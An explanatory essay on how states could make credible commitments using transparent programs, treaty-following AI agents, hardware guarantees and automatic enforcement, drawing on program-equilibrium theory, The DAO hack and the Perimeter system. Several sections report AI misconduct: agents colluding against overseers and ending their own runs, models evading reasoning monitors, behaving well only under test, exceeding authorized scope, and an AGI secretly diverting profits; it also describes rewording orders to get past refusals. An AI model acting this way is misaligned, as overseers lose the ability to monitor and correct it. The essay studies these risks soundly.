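Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that looks for a proof instead. FairBot keeps the cap if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will keep the cap with it, and otherwise it cheats. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot will never keep the cap while the other program cheats.

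It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Their rule seems to allow both to keep the cap, or both to fail to find a proof and cheat. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which outcome occurs. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a system like Peano arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

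Let P be the statement that A's FairBot keeps the cap, and Q the statement that B's does. The argument then runs as follows.

1. If P has a proof, B's FairBot will find it and keep the cap, so Q is true.
2. If Q has a proof, A's FairBot will find it and keep the cap, so P is true.
3. A proof of "P and Q" would give a proof of each, so both would be true.
4. All this follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it. The system can therefore prove "if 'P and Q' has a proof, then 'P and Q' is true".
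5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "P and Q". Both FairBots find the proof and keep the cap.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline why the theorem holds in a case like this. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs keep the cap." (Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove that S has a proof, and combine this with S to prove that both programs keep the cap. The programs find that proof and keep the cap. So if S has a proof, both programs keep the cap, which is what S states. This reasoning is itself a proof of S, so both programs keep the cap.

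FairBots can cooperate without being copies of each other, even if different teams write them in different programming languages. But FairBot also keeps the cap with a program that always complies, though it could get 5 by cheating. Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would cheat against a program that always cheats. PrudentBot keeps the cap with itself and with FairBot, but cheats a program that always complies. A state using PrudentBot would therefore exploit another state's unilateral restraint.

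A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. If the system can prove that, for all large k, a proof of the claim in at most f(k) characters would imply that the claim is true, and f(k) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of k, then the claim has a proof for every sufficiently large k. Two FairBots with a high enough limit on proof length therefore keep the cap.

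A program limited to proofs of ten characters could not even prove that a program that always cheats will cheat. Trying every possible text in order would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But if the programmers put the right proof first in the search, as Critch and colleagues suggest, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

### Programs that surprise their designers

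FairBot cheats unless it can prove that the other program will comply. A more lenient program would comply unless it can prove that the other will cheat. Two lenient programs nevertheless cheat each other if their search limits are high enough. A proof that both will cheat would make both cheat, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members the FairBot question over several talks. After discussing it for five minutes, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would cheat.

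In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered the open question of how a lenient program and FairBot act towards each other, for one fully specified proof system. In that system, FairBot cheats and the lenient program complies. Swapping the words "comply" and "cheat" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns the lenient program into FairBot. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and FairBot must be the one that cheats because no program can exploit it.

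Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. It concerns a program that cheats if it can prove "if I comply, the other will cheat". The published answer was that this program complies when the other program always complies. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will cheat would also prove the "if" statement and make the program cheat. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program cheats even though the other always complies.

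Critch and colleagues think that institutions could behave similarly. They advise organizations to replace lenient rules with FairBot's before revealing their inner workings. Two organizations with FairBot's rule could inspect each other, publish the records and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would be self-fulfilling, even though the statement would carry no penalty.

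Arms-control treaties mostly follow the lenient rule, since governments usually comply until they have evidence of a violation. Governments probably don't reason strictly enough for this logic to make them cheat when inspection improves. AI systems that reason from formal proofs might, and their designers could easily miss the problem.

### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a way to stop two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program keeps the cap without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program against its own code and copies what the other program does.

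When two of these programs meet, each simulation has some chance of being the last. If ε is 0.05, the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain keeps the cap, the one that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the start, so both states get 3. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

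A state that submits a constant cheat gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 the rest of the time, so its average payoff is

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2.

This is far below the 3 it would get by submitting the same program as its rival. A lower ε would reduce the cheat's payoff further but lengthen the chain of simulations. A high ε can make occasional cheating profitable. If ε were 1/2, for example, a program that cheated at random one time in ten would earn about 3.05. With these payoffs, ε can be no higher than 1/3 if such cheating is to be unprofitable.

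Two states would not have to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program cooperates with FairBot, and also with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates the program's occasional unconditional cooperation. The program that recognizes only copies cooperates with none of them.

The table shows what a state would earn with each program when ε is 0.05 and the proof searches are long enough.

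| State's own program | Against the same program | Against FairBot | Against one that always complies | Against one that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lenient | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Simulation becomes harder with three or more states. If each program had to simulate two others with probability 0.95, every simulation would start 1.9 more on average, and the total could grow without limit. It would also be hard to tell which program to punish, because one that cheats in a simulation may be punishing a third. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs can then coordinate when to stop and work out which one cheated first.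 Without that shared sequence, simulation cannot support every agreement that would otherwise be possible.

### Code does not choose the terms

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided each gets at least its floor. This theorem applies to a single round, whereas the ordinary folk theorem requires patient players who meet repeatedly.

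In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a similar result for two players who can make conditional commitments of the form "I will do this if you commit to that". Simple commitment devices are enough to support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its floor. Either player may decline to make a commitment.

Under these theorems, agreements don't require patience, but just as many are possible. One example is the lopsided treaty under which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. In a single round, A's program could break the cap with probability one half, while B's always kept it. If either state submitted a different program, the other's program would be certain to break the cap. B would still accept the treaty, since it would otherwise get at most 1. In the repeated game this treaty required a discount factor of about 0.84, but here it would hold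 even if neither state cared about the future.

A is in effect using its program to threaten an arms race that A doesn't want. The threat is believable because nobody reconsiders it once the program is running. If A's program could also simulate B's, it could check whether B would accept unequal terms and demand them only in that case. B could protect itself by submitting a program that always refuses unequal terms, but if A had submitted one that always insists on them, they would end up in the arms race.

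*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this kind of failure with a scheduling example. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each person's favourite slot is worth 3 to them and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each person expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, each submits a program that insists on their own favourite slot, and they never meet. Reading the code doesn't help because each person has to choose a program before seeing the other's.

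DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. If the original instructions would lead to a bad outcome, both programs switch to an improvement that each was already willing to accept, such as the third slot. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, neither player has a reason to leave renegotiation out of its program. Renegotiation guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. The players may still dispute any gains above that.

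Most of this theory also assumes that nobody has private information, the other main cause of war in Fearon's account. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal a player's private information only if certain conditions are met, and identifies circumstances in which this leads to an efficient agreement. A government could use such a device to disclose its military strength only to a rival that had committed to a settlement.

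### Language models as programmers

For years, these programs were mainly theoretical. Language models can now write short programs and judge what other programs are likely to do, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading models do both, in pairs and in simulated evolving populations. Some of the resulting programs were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that open-source games are a workable setting for studying and encouraging cooperation.

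The deceptive programs show that code isn't always reliable evidence of good faith. Misleading code can fool a language model that judges a program by reading it, but it can't fool FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a program in response to another player's code, then improve it using its payoffs and software test results. The method worked on several standard coordination games and on a cooperative foraging task in a simulated grid. These tasks are easier than enforcing a weapons cap, because players who want to work together have little reason to disguise their code.

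In both sets of experiments, the players could read the programs that the language models wrote, but not the models themselves. This matters for a treaty if the same model can later write a different program.

### How much transparency is enough

Real inspectors would see only part of a rival's system. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. It cooperated if the estimate put a high enough total probability on programs it would cooperate with if it could identify them.

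Transparency in this experiment ranged from 0, where the programs had no information about each other, to 1, where each could identify the other exactly. When programs had to be at least 80% confident before complying, both sides always cheated in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14 or less, while programs that needed certainty required full transparency.

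The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about a few pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but it does not appear at a single point. The numbers also depend on the choice of programs, so they are weak evidence of how much access treaty inspectors would need.

Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger because AI systems could collude against the people overseeing them. They point to reports on OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. If two states each sent an AI inspector into a sealed data centre, and the inspectors could read each other well enough to cooperate, they might also be able to collude against both governments.

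### From programs to states

The theory assumes that the code each player shows is the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which for the weapons cap means that both states cheat.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a state secretly replaces its program with one that cheats, and the other side has a probability d of discovering this before its own program acts. The cheat gets 5 if the swap succeeds and 1 if it fails, so honesty pays if

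3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 1/2.

If an undetected violation brought a victory worth 100 instead of 5, d would have to be about 98%. States using programs that read each other therefore don't need to be patient, but they still need inspections. To check which code was running, inspectors would need secure chips or the other data-centre methods, all of which have weaknesses. They would also have to detect any swap of code before the other program acted, whereas in the repeated game the injured state could retaliate years later.

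A second assumption is that the program decides everything the player does. A government that submits a FairBot still has soldiers, scientists and other AI systems. If it puts FairBot in charge of its declared weapons factories and builds a secret one elsewhere, the proof will still be valid, but it won't protect the other side. Before relying on the proof, the other side would have to check that nobody else was acting for the same government, which is as hard as finding hidden factories or chips.

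The program's own government must also be unable to overrule it, at least until it has acted. If the program would obey a last-minute order to cheat, nobody can prove from its code that it will keep the cap, so a FairBot on the other side will cheat. Governments could make their programs credible by giving up the power to overrule them, but then they could not correct a program's mistakes.

Another difficulty is that the most capable AI systems are neural networks, not short programs. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. Even tiny programs are laborious to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics for their results. But AI models wrote most of it in about two months, so such proofs may be quickly becoming easier to produce.

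Simulating a model doesn't require understanding its network, but a government would have to let its rival run the model, which could expose valuable secrets. The model might also recognize the simulation and behave well only there. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, testing can deter cheating only if the system can't tell a test from the real thing. It would be hard to simulate an international crisis convincingly, with everything a military AI would expect to see.

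States could instead put a short, readable program in charge of one important action and leave the neural networks outside it. This would work best if the action were itself digital. Under AI 2040's Plan A, for example, some chips would need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Each country could have a program send the codes only if it could prove that the other country's program would do the same. But if the codes depended on the number of missiles in a rival's silos, inspectors would have to count the missiles, and the program could be no more reliable than their count.

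Countries can make similar conditional promises through legislation, without any AI. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. Legislators can easily read other countries' bills, but they can also repeal the laws they pass.

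## States that bind themselves through treaty-following AI

Governments will probably hand much of their work to large AI models, but nobody can yet read such a model's code and prove how it will behave. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes making these models follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It builds on *Law-Following AI* (2025), a similar proposal for domestic law.

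### From an order to a refusal

Suppose two states have agreed not to deploy autonomous attack drones within 300 kilometres of their border, and one of them uses an AI agent to run its military transport. An official orders the agent to move 400 drones to a base 250 kilometres from the border and describes the move as maintenance.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes checks that the agent could write out before acting. It would first look for ways the order might breach the treaty, and notice that the base is inside the zone. It would then find the relevant clause and consider what it could mean. If "deploy" covers any drone in the zone, the move is a breach, but if it covers only drones that are ready to fly, maintenance may be allowed. The agent would consult other relevant law and any rulings on the clause, and rank the possible readings. Finally, it would compare the chance of a breach with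 the legal risk the treaty allows. If it estimated a 30% chance and the limit was 5%, it would refuse, and might suggest a depot outside the zone.

After a refusal, the official could reword the request and try again. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that small changes in wording can change a model's answer. If the agent wrongly approved 2% of rewordings, an official who tried 50 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The official could also divide the job among several agents, each of which might judge its own part lawful. If the agents only refused requests, the other state would not learn of any of this, though the treaty could require automatic notification.

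### Who interprets the treaty

By default, the agent would apply the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, it would give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and take account of later agreements between the parties and how they have applied the treaty. If the meaning was still unclear, the agent could check the negotiating records, which might show whether the negotiators meant to allow repair depots.

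Some of this evidence is easy to fake. In 2025 researchers found a pro-Russian network publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could similarly flood the internet with invented examples of both sides storing drones near the border. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could accept only authenticated records.

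The two states could instead write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal for the agents to follow. Its judges could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent encountered them. People would still make the final decisions, but a state might withdraw if the rulings departed too far from what it thought it had signed.

The agents may also disagree without either making a mistake. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that governments will want agents that favour their own side to some degree when several readings of a treaty are defensible. Each side's agent might then approve deployments that the other side considers violations.

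Under the proposal, international law would treat the agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, since the agent depends on that state's computers and the state can direct it or shut it down. The agent would be neither a legal person nor a party to the treaty. If it moved the drones in breach of the treaty, the state would be responsible even if no official had intended a violation. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law attributes a machine's acts to a state in this way, so the treaty could include an explicit rule. Without one, a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty binds only states and does not apply to it.

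### Promises made before AGI

*Treaty-Following AI* calls its mechanism self-executing because the agents refuse to violate the treaty, so nobody has to detect a violation or be willing to punish it. The other side could verify the mechanism if it could inspect the agents themselves, which might be less intrusive than inspecting everything a government did with them.

The proposal also responds to a danger that AI would create. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on promises made before AGI about conduct after it, argues that an AI that serves only its owner's wishes would make such promises harder to believe. Suppose two companies agree to share the profits from AGI, and one builds an AGI to make its shareholders as rich as possible. That AGI could secretly earn money through a second agent and send it directly to the shareholders. Because the money would never appear in the company's accounts,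 the other company would struggle to claim its share, and it would be reluctant to sign if it foresaw this.

Human government staff sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An AI loyal only to its government would lack these restraints. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A loyal AI might even violate a treaty without orders if it thought its government would benefit. The other side could not easily tell whether an official had ordered the violation, so even a government that wanted to comply would have trouble proving its good faith. Treaty-following agents could restore some of the restraint that human staff now provide.

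### Reassurance from a country far ahead

Promises are especially hard to believe when one side may soon be able to break them with impunity. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure whether AI could provide such an advantage, but a rival might start a preventive war out of fear that it could.

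They identify two obstacles. A penalty that would deter the United States today might no longer do so once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American aims might also change if new leaders took office or if power changed the current ones.

In their model, the United States could not prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either one 10. A restrained United States would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then achieve dominance. Paying therefore wouldn't show that the United States was restrained. A penalty that applied only if the United States broke its promise could work, but it would have to be at least 100.

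Patell and Guest review a range of options.

| Option | How it could reassure rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | It gives rivals up-to-date evidence of American aims | Assurances are cheap, and aims can change |
| AI models that respect other countries' sovereignty | They refuse to help with trampling | Users can often get round refusals |
| Chips that block certain AI capabilities | The most threatening systems never exist | Permitted research could still produce new weapons |
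| Restrained appointees and more oversight by Congress | A surprise attack becomes politically harder | Voters may not punish an attack that benefits them |
| American AI chips held abroad | The host can seize or destroy them after an attack | The United States may not need them, or may take them back |
| Weapons that work only in defence | They cannot carry out a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons remain |
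| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Attacking becomes expensive | False alarms could be disastrous |

The details would matter. One war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might end sooner and so fall outside that definition. Weapons built not to enter certain areas may be more practical than weapons built to fire only after an attack, because working out where a weapon is takes less judgement than working out who started a war.

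Patell and Guest find that commitment is hardest when American superiority is certain. If rivals were also sure that the United States would want to trample them, these measures would probably not fully reassure them. Major policy changes combined with technical breakthroughs might still make a promise credible in some cases.

Uncertainty about whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage makes it easier to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war and 100 if the United States gained the advantage and abused it. The rival will attack if it thinks the overall chance of abuse is above 20%. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States must convince it that the chance of abuse is below 20%. If it sees only a 25% chance of such an advantage, it will hold back as long as it thinks the United States would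 be less than 80% likely to abuse it. The promise not to abuse the advantage might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

### Retraining, replacing and hiding agents

The official in the drone example could also use a different agent. A government could replace the agent with a newer one, or keep an undeclared agent for work that the declared one would refuse. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can also cheaply undo common forms of training that make it refuse requests. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an AI agent's promise may be only cheap talk, because people can start and stop agents at will and an agent may have no stable reputation to protect.

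*Treaty-Following AI* replies that inspectors could compare an agent's weights with an approved version. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. It adds that states may struggle to hide large data centres. These replies depend on methods for checking what runs on a chip, which still need development. They are also more convincing for activities that need a lot of computing power, since a small hidden model or a few human planners could organize the movement of 400 drones.

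*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would let a government bind itself to rules for a fixed period. Even the chips' owner could not cancel the rules early, and the chips could prove to others that the rules were in force. If both sides made five-year commitments and promised to renew them two years before they expired, a missed renewal would give the other side two years' warning. But the technology would not bind ordinary chips, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

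The agents could also refuse to help build successors that lacked the same restrictions. Patell and Guest warn that the restriction would have to survive many generations of AI, which would be harder than controlling one model. The restriction could also make dangerous mistakes in an AI's goals harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious goals. *Treaty-Following AI* doubts that governments would give agents enough access and authority to enforce such a rule, and warns that doing so could be dangerous if the agents were misaligned.

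Another approach is to control what an agent can do instead of relying on its judgement. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) criticizes legal definitions of AI agents for treating text prediction as deliberation, and argues that rules should focus on the software around a model and the tools it can use. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce agreed limits on an agent's dealings with a computer system, so that neither party has to trust the other's agent. The proposal is meant for commercial agents, but in the drone example, a similar check in the transport system could reject any destination inside the zone, whatever the agent thought "deploy" meant. The check would not stop officials from arranging transport outside that system.

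If the treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, as the ABM Treaty did, even an AI agent that followed the treaty perfectly could lawfully move the drones once the six months had passed.

### Whether developers can vouch for their models

Even if nobody tampers with the agent, the other state needs evidence that the agent will refuse prohibited orders. One possible source is its chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers or acts, but these steps may not show how the model reached its conclusion. *Treaty-Following AI* describes work by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who found that models could explain the correct method for identifying customary international law without using it. In other experiments, researchers found that penalizing a model for writing down plans to misbehave could teach it to hide them.

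In September 2026, OpenAI said that models in the class of its new GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of them hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Yet the company's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning. A model can therefore become better behaved while its behaviour becomes harder to check, and that improvement would do little to reassure a rival government that does not trust the model's owner.

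Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. If that happened, the written legal checks in *Treaty-Following AI* would give a rival state little evidence that an AI was following a treaty.

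Developers have also had trouble keeping models within the authority they are given. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth AI hacking incident the same month, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). These cases show that developers sometimes find such problems and act on them, but they also suggest that a treaty would need more than a developer's assurance that its model will stay within its authority.

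*Treaty-Following AI* replies that states might not need to understand an agent's reasoning. They could test it until both sides accepted its decisions, much as people rely on human judges without reading their minds. But if an agent passed 3,000 representative tests without a breach, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 comparable decisions a year would breach the treaty about 100 times. The test results would be even weaker evidence if the agent could tell tests from real orders.

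### What a rival would need to see

Before relying on the transport agent, the other state would want to choose some of the tests itself, including direct and disguised orders to break the treaty. It would need proof that the agent in use was the one it had tested, and a warning if anyone changed it. It would also have to check that the agent received accurate information about the drones and their destination, and that no other agent or human team could move the drones instead.

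Checking that the agent controls all of a state's drones could be as hard as watching the drones themselves. The other side would gain little from inspecting the agent if satellites could already count the drones, but if nobody could see them, the agent's good behaviour would not show that it controlled them all.

Treaty-following agents would be more useful where a violation required a huge amount of AI labour, as a secret programme of automated AI research might. If the declared agents refused to take part, the government would have to retrain them or run many others on hidden chips. Either would take time and leave evidence for inspectors to find, but the refusals would help only if inspectors found it before the programme succeeded.

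## Automatic enforcement: The DAO and the Soviet Perimeter system

An AI agent that refuses to break a treaty does not punish a government that breaks it by other means. Someone still has to impose a penalty, and the injured states may prefer not to. The DAO, an investment fund in 2016, and Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system in the 1980s, were both designed to get around this kind of reluctance by acting without waiting for their owners to decide.

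### A fund run by its own code

The DAO was a fund on Ethereum, a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers jointly maintain). The fund consisted of a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when its conditions are met. Members voted on investments, and no manager could overrule the program. The DAO raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). According to the fund's website, no explanation or document could add to what the code provided.

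A member who wanted to leave could call a function named "split". It moved the member's share of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a new "child" fund, paid out any reward the member was due, and only then set the member's balance to zero. This order was a flaw because the member could be another program, which ran when it was paid and could call "split" again before its balance was set to zero. A member with 100 ether that did this 30 times would move 3,000 ether out of the fund. On 17 June an attacker used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $60 million and about a third of the fund.

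The attacker could not spend the ether yet because the child fund's rules locked it for about 27 days, as Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Buterin backed a "soft fork", a software change that would make Ethereum's computers reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its child funds. But researchers found a flaw in this too, described in Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016). An attacker could have swamped the network with transactions that took a lot of computing but cost nothing to send because they were then rejected. Meanwhile, volunteers used the original flaw to move the rest of the fund's ether out of the attacker's reach.

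### Whether the code's result should stand

An open letter claiming to be from the attacker said that splitting to get extra ether was a feature of the code, and that taking the ether back would be "seizure of my legitimate and rightful ether". The fund's own terms made this claim hard to rebut. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd objected in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that Ethereum had worked correctly and that The DAO was only one program running on it.

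Still, the members had not meant to give their money to whoever found a bug. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so its failure also hurt people who had never invested in it. The price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13 in a day.

The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the money. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single organization could make the decision. A vote weighted by ether holdings would decide whether the main software adopted the fork by default. According to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), 87% of the weighted vote was in favour, but only 5.5% of all ether was used to vote.

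The fork took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where members could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. It erased no past transactions. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new transactions, followed the fork at once. Six days later, *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced that the Foundation was putting its resources behind the new chain.

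A minority kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether. The Ethereum Classic declaration of independence calls the blockchain "absolute truth". Supporters add on the Ethereum Classic website that the fork did not fix a fault in Ethereum and was based on a "highly questionable" vote.

DuPont (2017) observes that during the crisis, ordinary persuasion among people who already knew each other replaced the promised government by code. Reijers, Wuisman and Mannan (2018) ask whether the attack created what the jurist Carl Schmitt called a state of exception, in which the normal rules stop applying. Schmitt held that whoever decides on the exception is sovereign. On Ethereum, the developers and miners held that power, although The DAO's terms never mentioned them.

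### When the result stands

The DAO case suggests that automatic enforcement lasts only while the people who control the underlying system leave it alone. They sometimes do leave it alone. In November 2017, an Ethereum user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether. In April 2018, most votes went against a proposal to restore the program, so the ether stayed frozen.

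Whether people intervene seems to depend largely on how many of them have to agree. On 30 August 2026 an attacker inflated the price of a token and used it as security to borrow $120.4 million on Cronos, a smaller blockchain. Cronos's operators halted the network and discarded 10,961 blocks of transactions, which recovered about $111.2 million (The Block, *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback*, 2026). The other $9.19 million had already been moved to other networks. The rollback also erased nearly two hours of unrelated transactions (Daodu, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, 2026). Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum would be much harder to rewind because thousands of independent operators around the world would have to coordinate.

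An even smaller group can be enough. In April 2026 the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, took 30,766 ether from someone who had exploited another project, Kelp. The council did this without the private key that is supposed to be the only way to move such funds. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the council briefly changed one contract, moved the ether and changed the contract back, all in a single transaction.

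But attackers can also target an override. Mondaq's *DeFi Exploits, On-chain Interventions, And The Private Key* describes how thieves posing as a trading firm spent months befriending people at another project, Drift. They got its security council to give approvals that worked like a signed blank cheque, then took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

In the Kelp case, the programs worked as designed but acted on false information. Kelp relied on a single verifier to confirm messages from other networks. When the verifier confirmed a fake message, the programs released tokens worth about $292 million. A treaty contract would have the same weakness. Suppose two states each lock up $10 billion, and a program pays a state's deposit to the other if inspectors report that it violated the treaty. The program would enforce a false report as reliably as a true one. It also could not dismantle a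 missile, and a state might value the missile more than its $10 billion deposit.

Two governments could still find such a contract useful, because neither could keep its deposit by refusing to pay. But if they ran it on computers they controlled together, they could change it whenever both agreed. It would be harder to change on a public blockchain, but they would be relying on thousands of strangers to leave it alone.

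### How automatic Perimeter was

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. They built Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, so that the order could still go out. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* presumes that the Soviet Union built systems that sensors alone could trigger. The most detailed accounts do not support this. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, and David Hoffman, in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), both describe a system that included people.

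First, the high command had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system then used light, radiation and seismic sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked its communication links with the high command. If it detected explosions and the links were down, the decision to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. In a test in November 1984, one of these rockets successfully ordered a missile to launch.

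According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version without the officers and rejected it. It is less clear how much choice the officers had, since they had instructions to launch if the conditions were met and nobody can know whether they would have obeyed. These accounts depend heavily on the memories of a few insiders because the Russian government has not published the design.

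The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, and most Americans first heard of it in October 1993, when the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. Perimeter could not have deterred an American planner who did not know about it and believed that destroying Moscow would prevent retaliation. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* made the same point with a doomsday machine that the Soviets had not yet announced.

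Secrecy made more sense if Perimeter had another purpose. Yarynich told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about the system in *Wired* in 2009, that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If their radars showed incoming missiles, they would have only minutes to decide whether to launch before they died. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the warning was real, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. Secrecy may also have protected the system, since details would have helped American planners target the bunker and the rockets.

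### Kahn and Schelling on doomsday machines

The strategist Herman Kahn imagined a fully automatic version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A computer deep underground would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, for example, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, certain to act, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought a doomsday machine could do well on every criterion except control, and he rejected it for that reason. Even if a failure was very unlikely, it would kill too many people, and nobody could step in to stop it.

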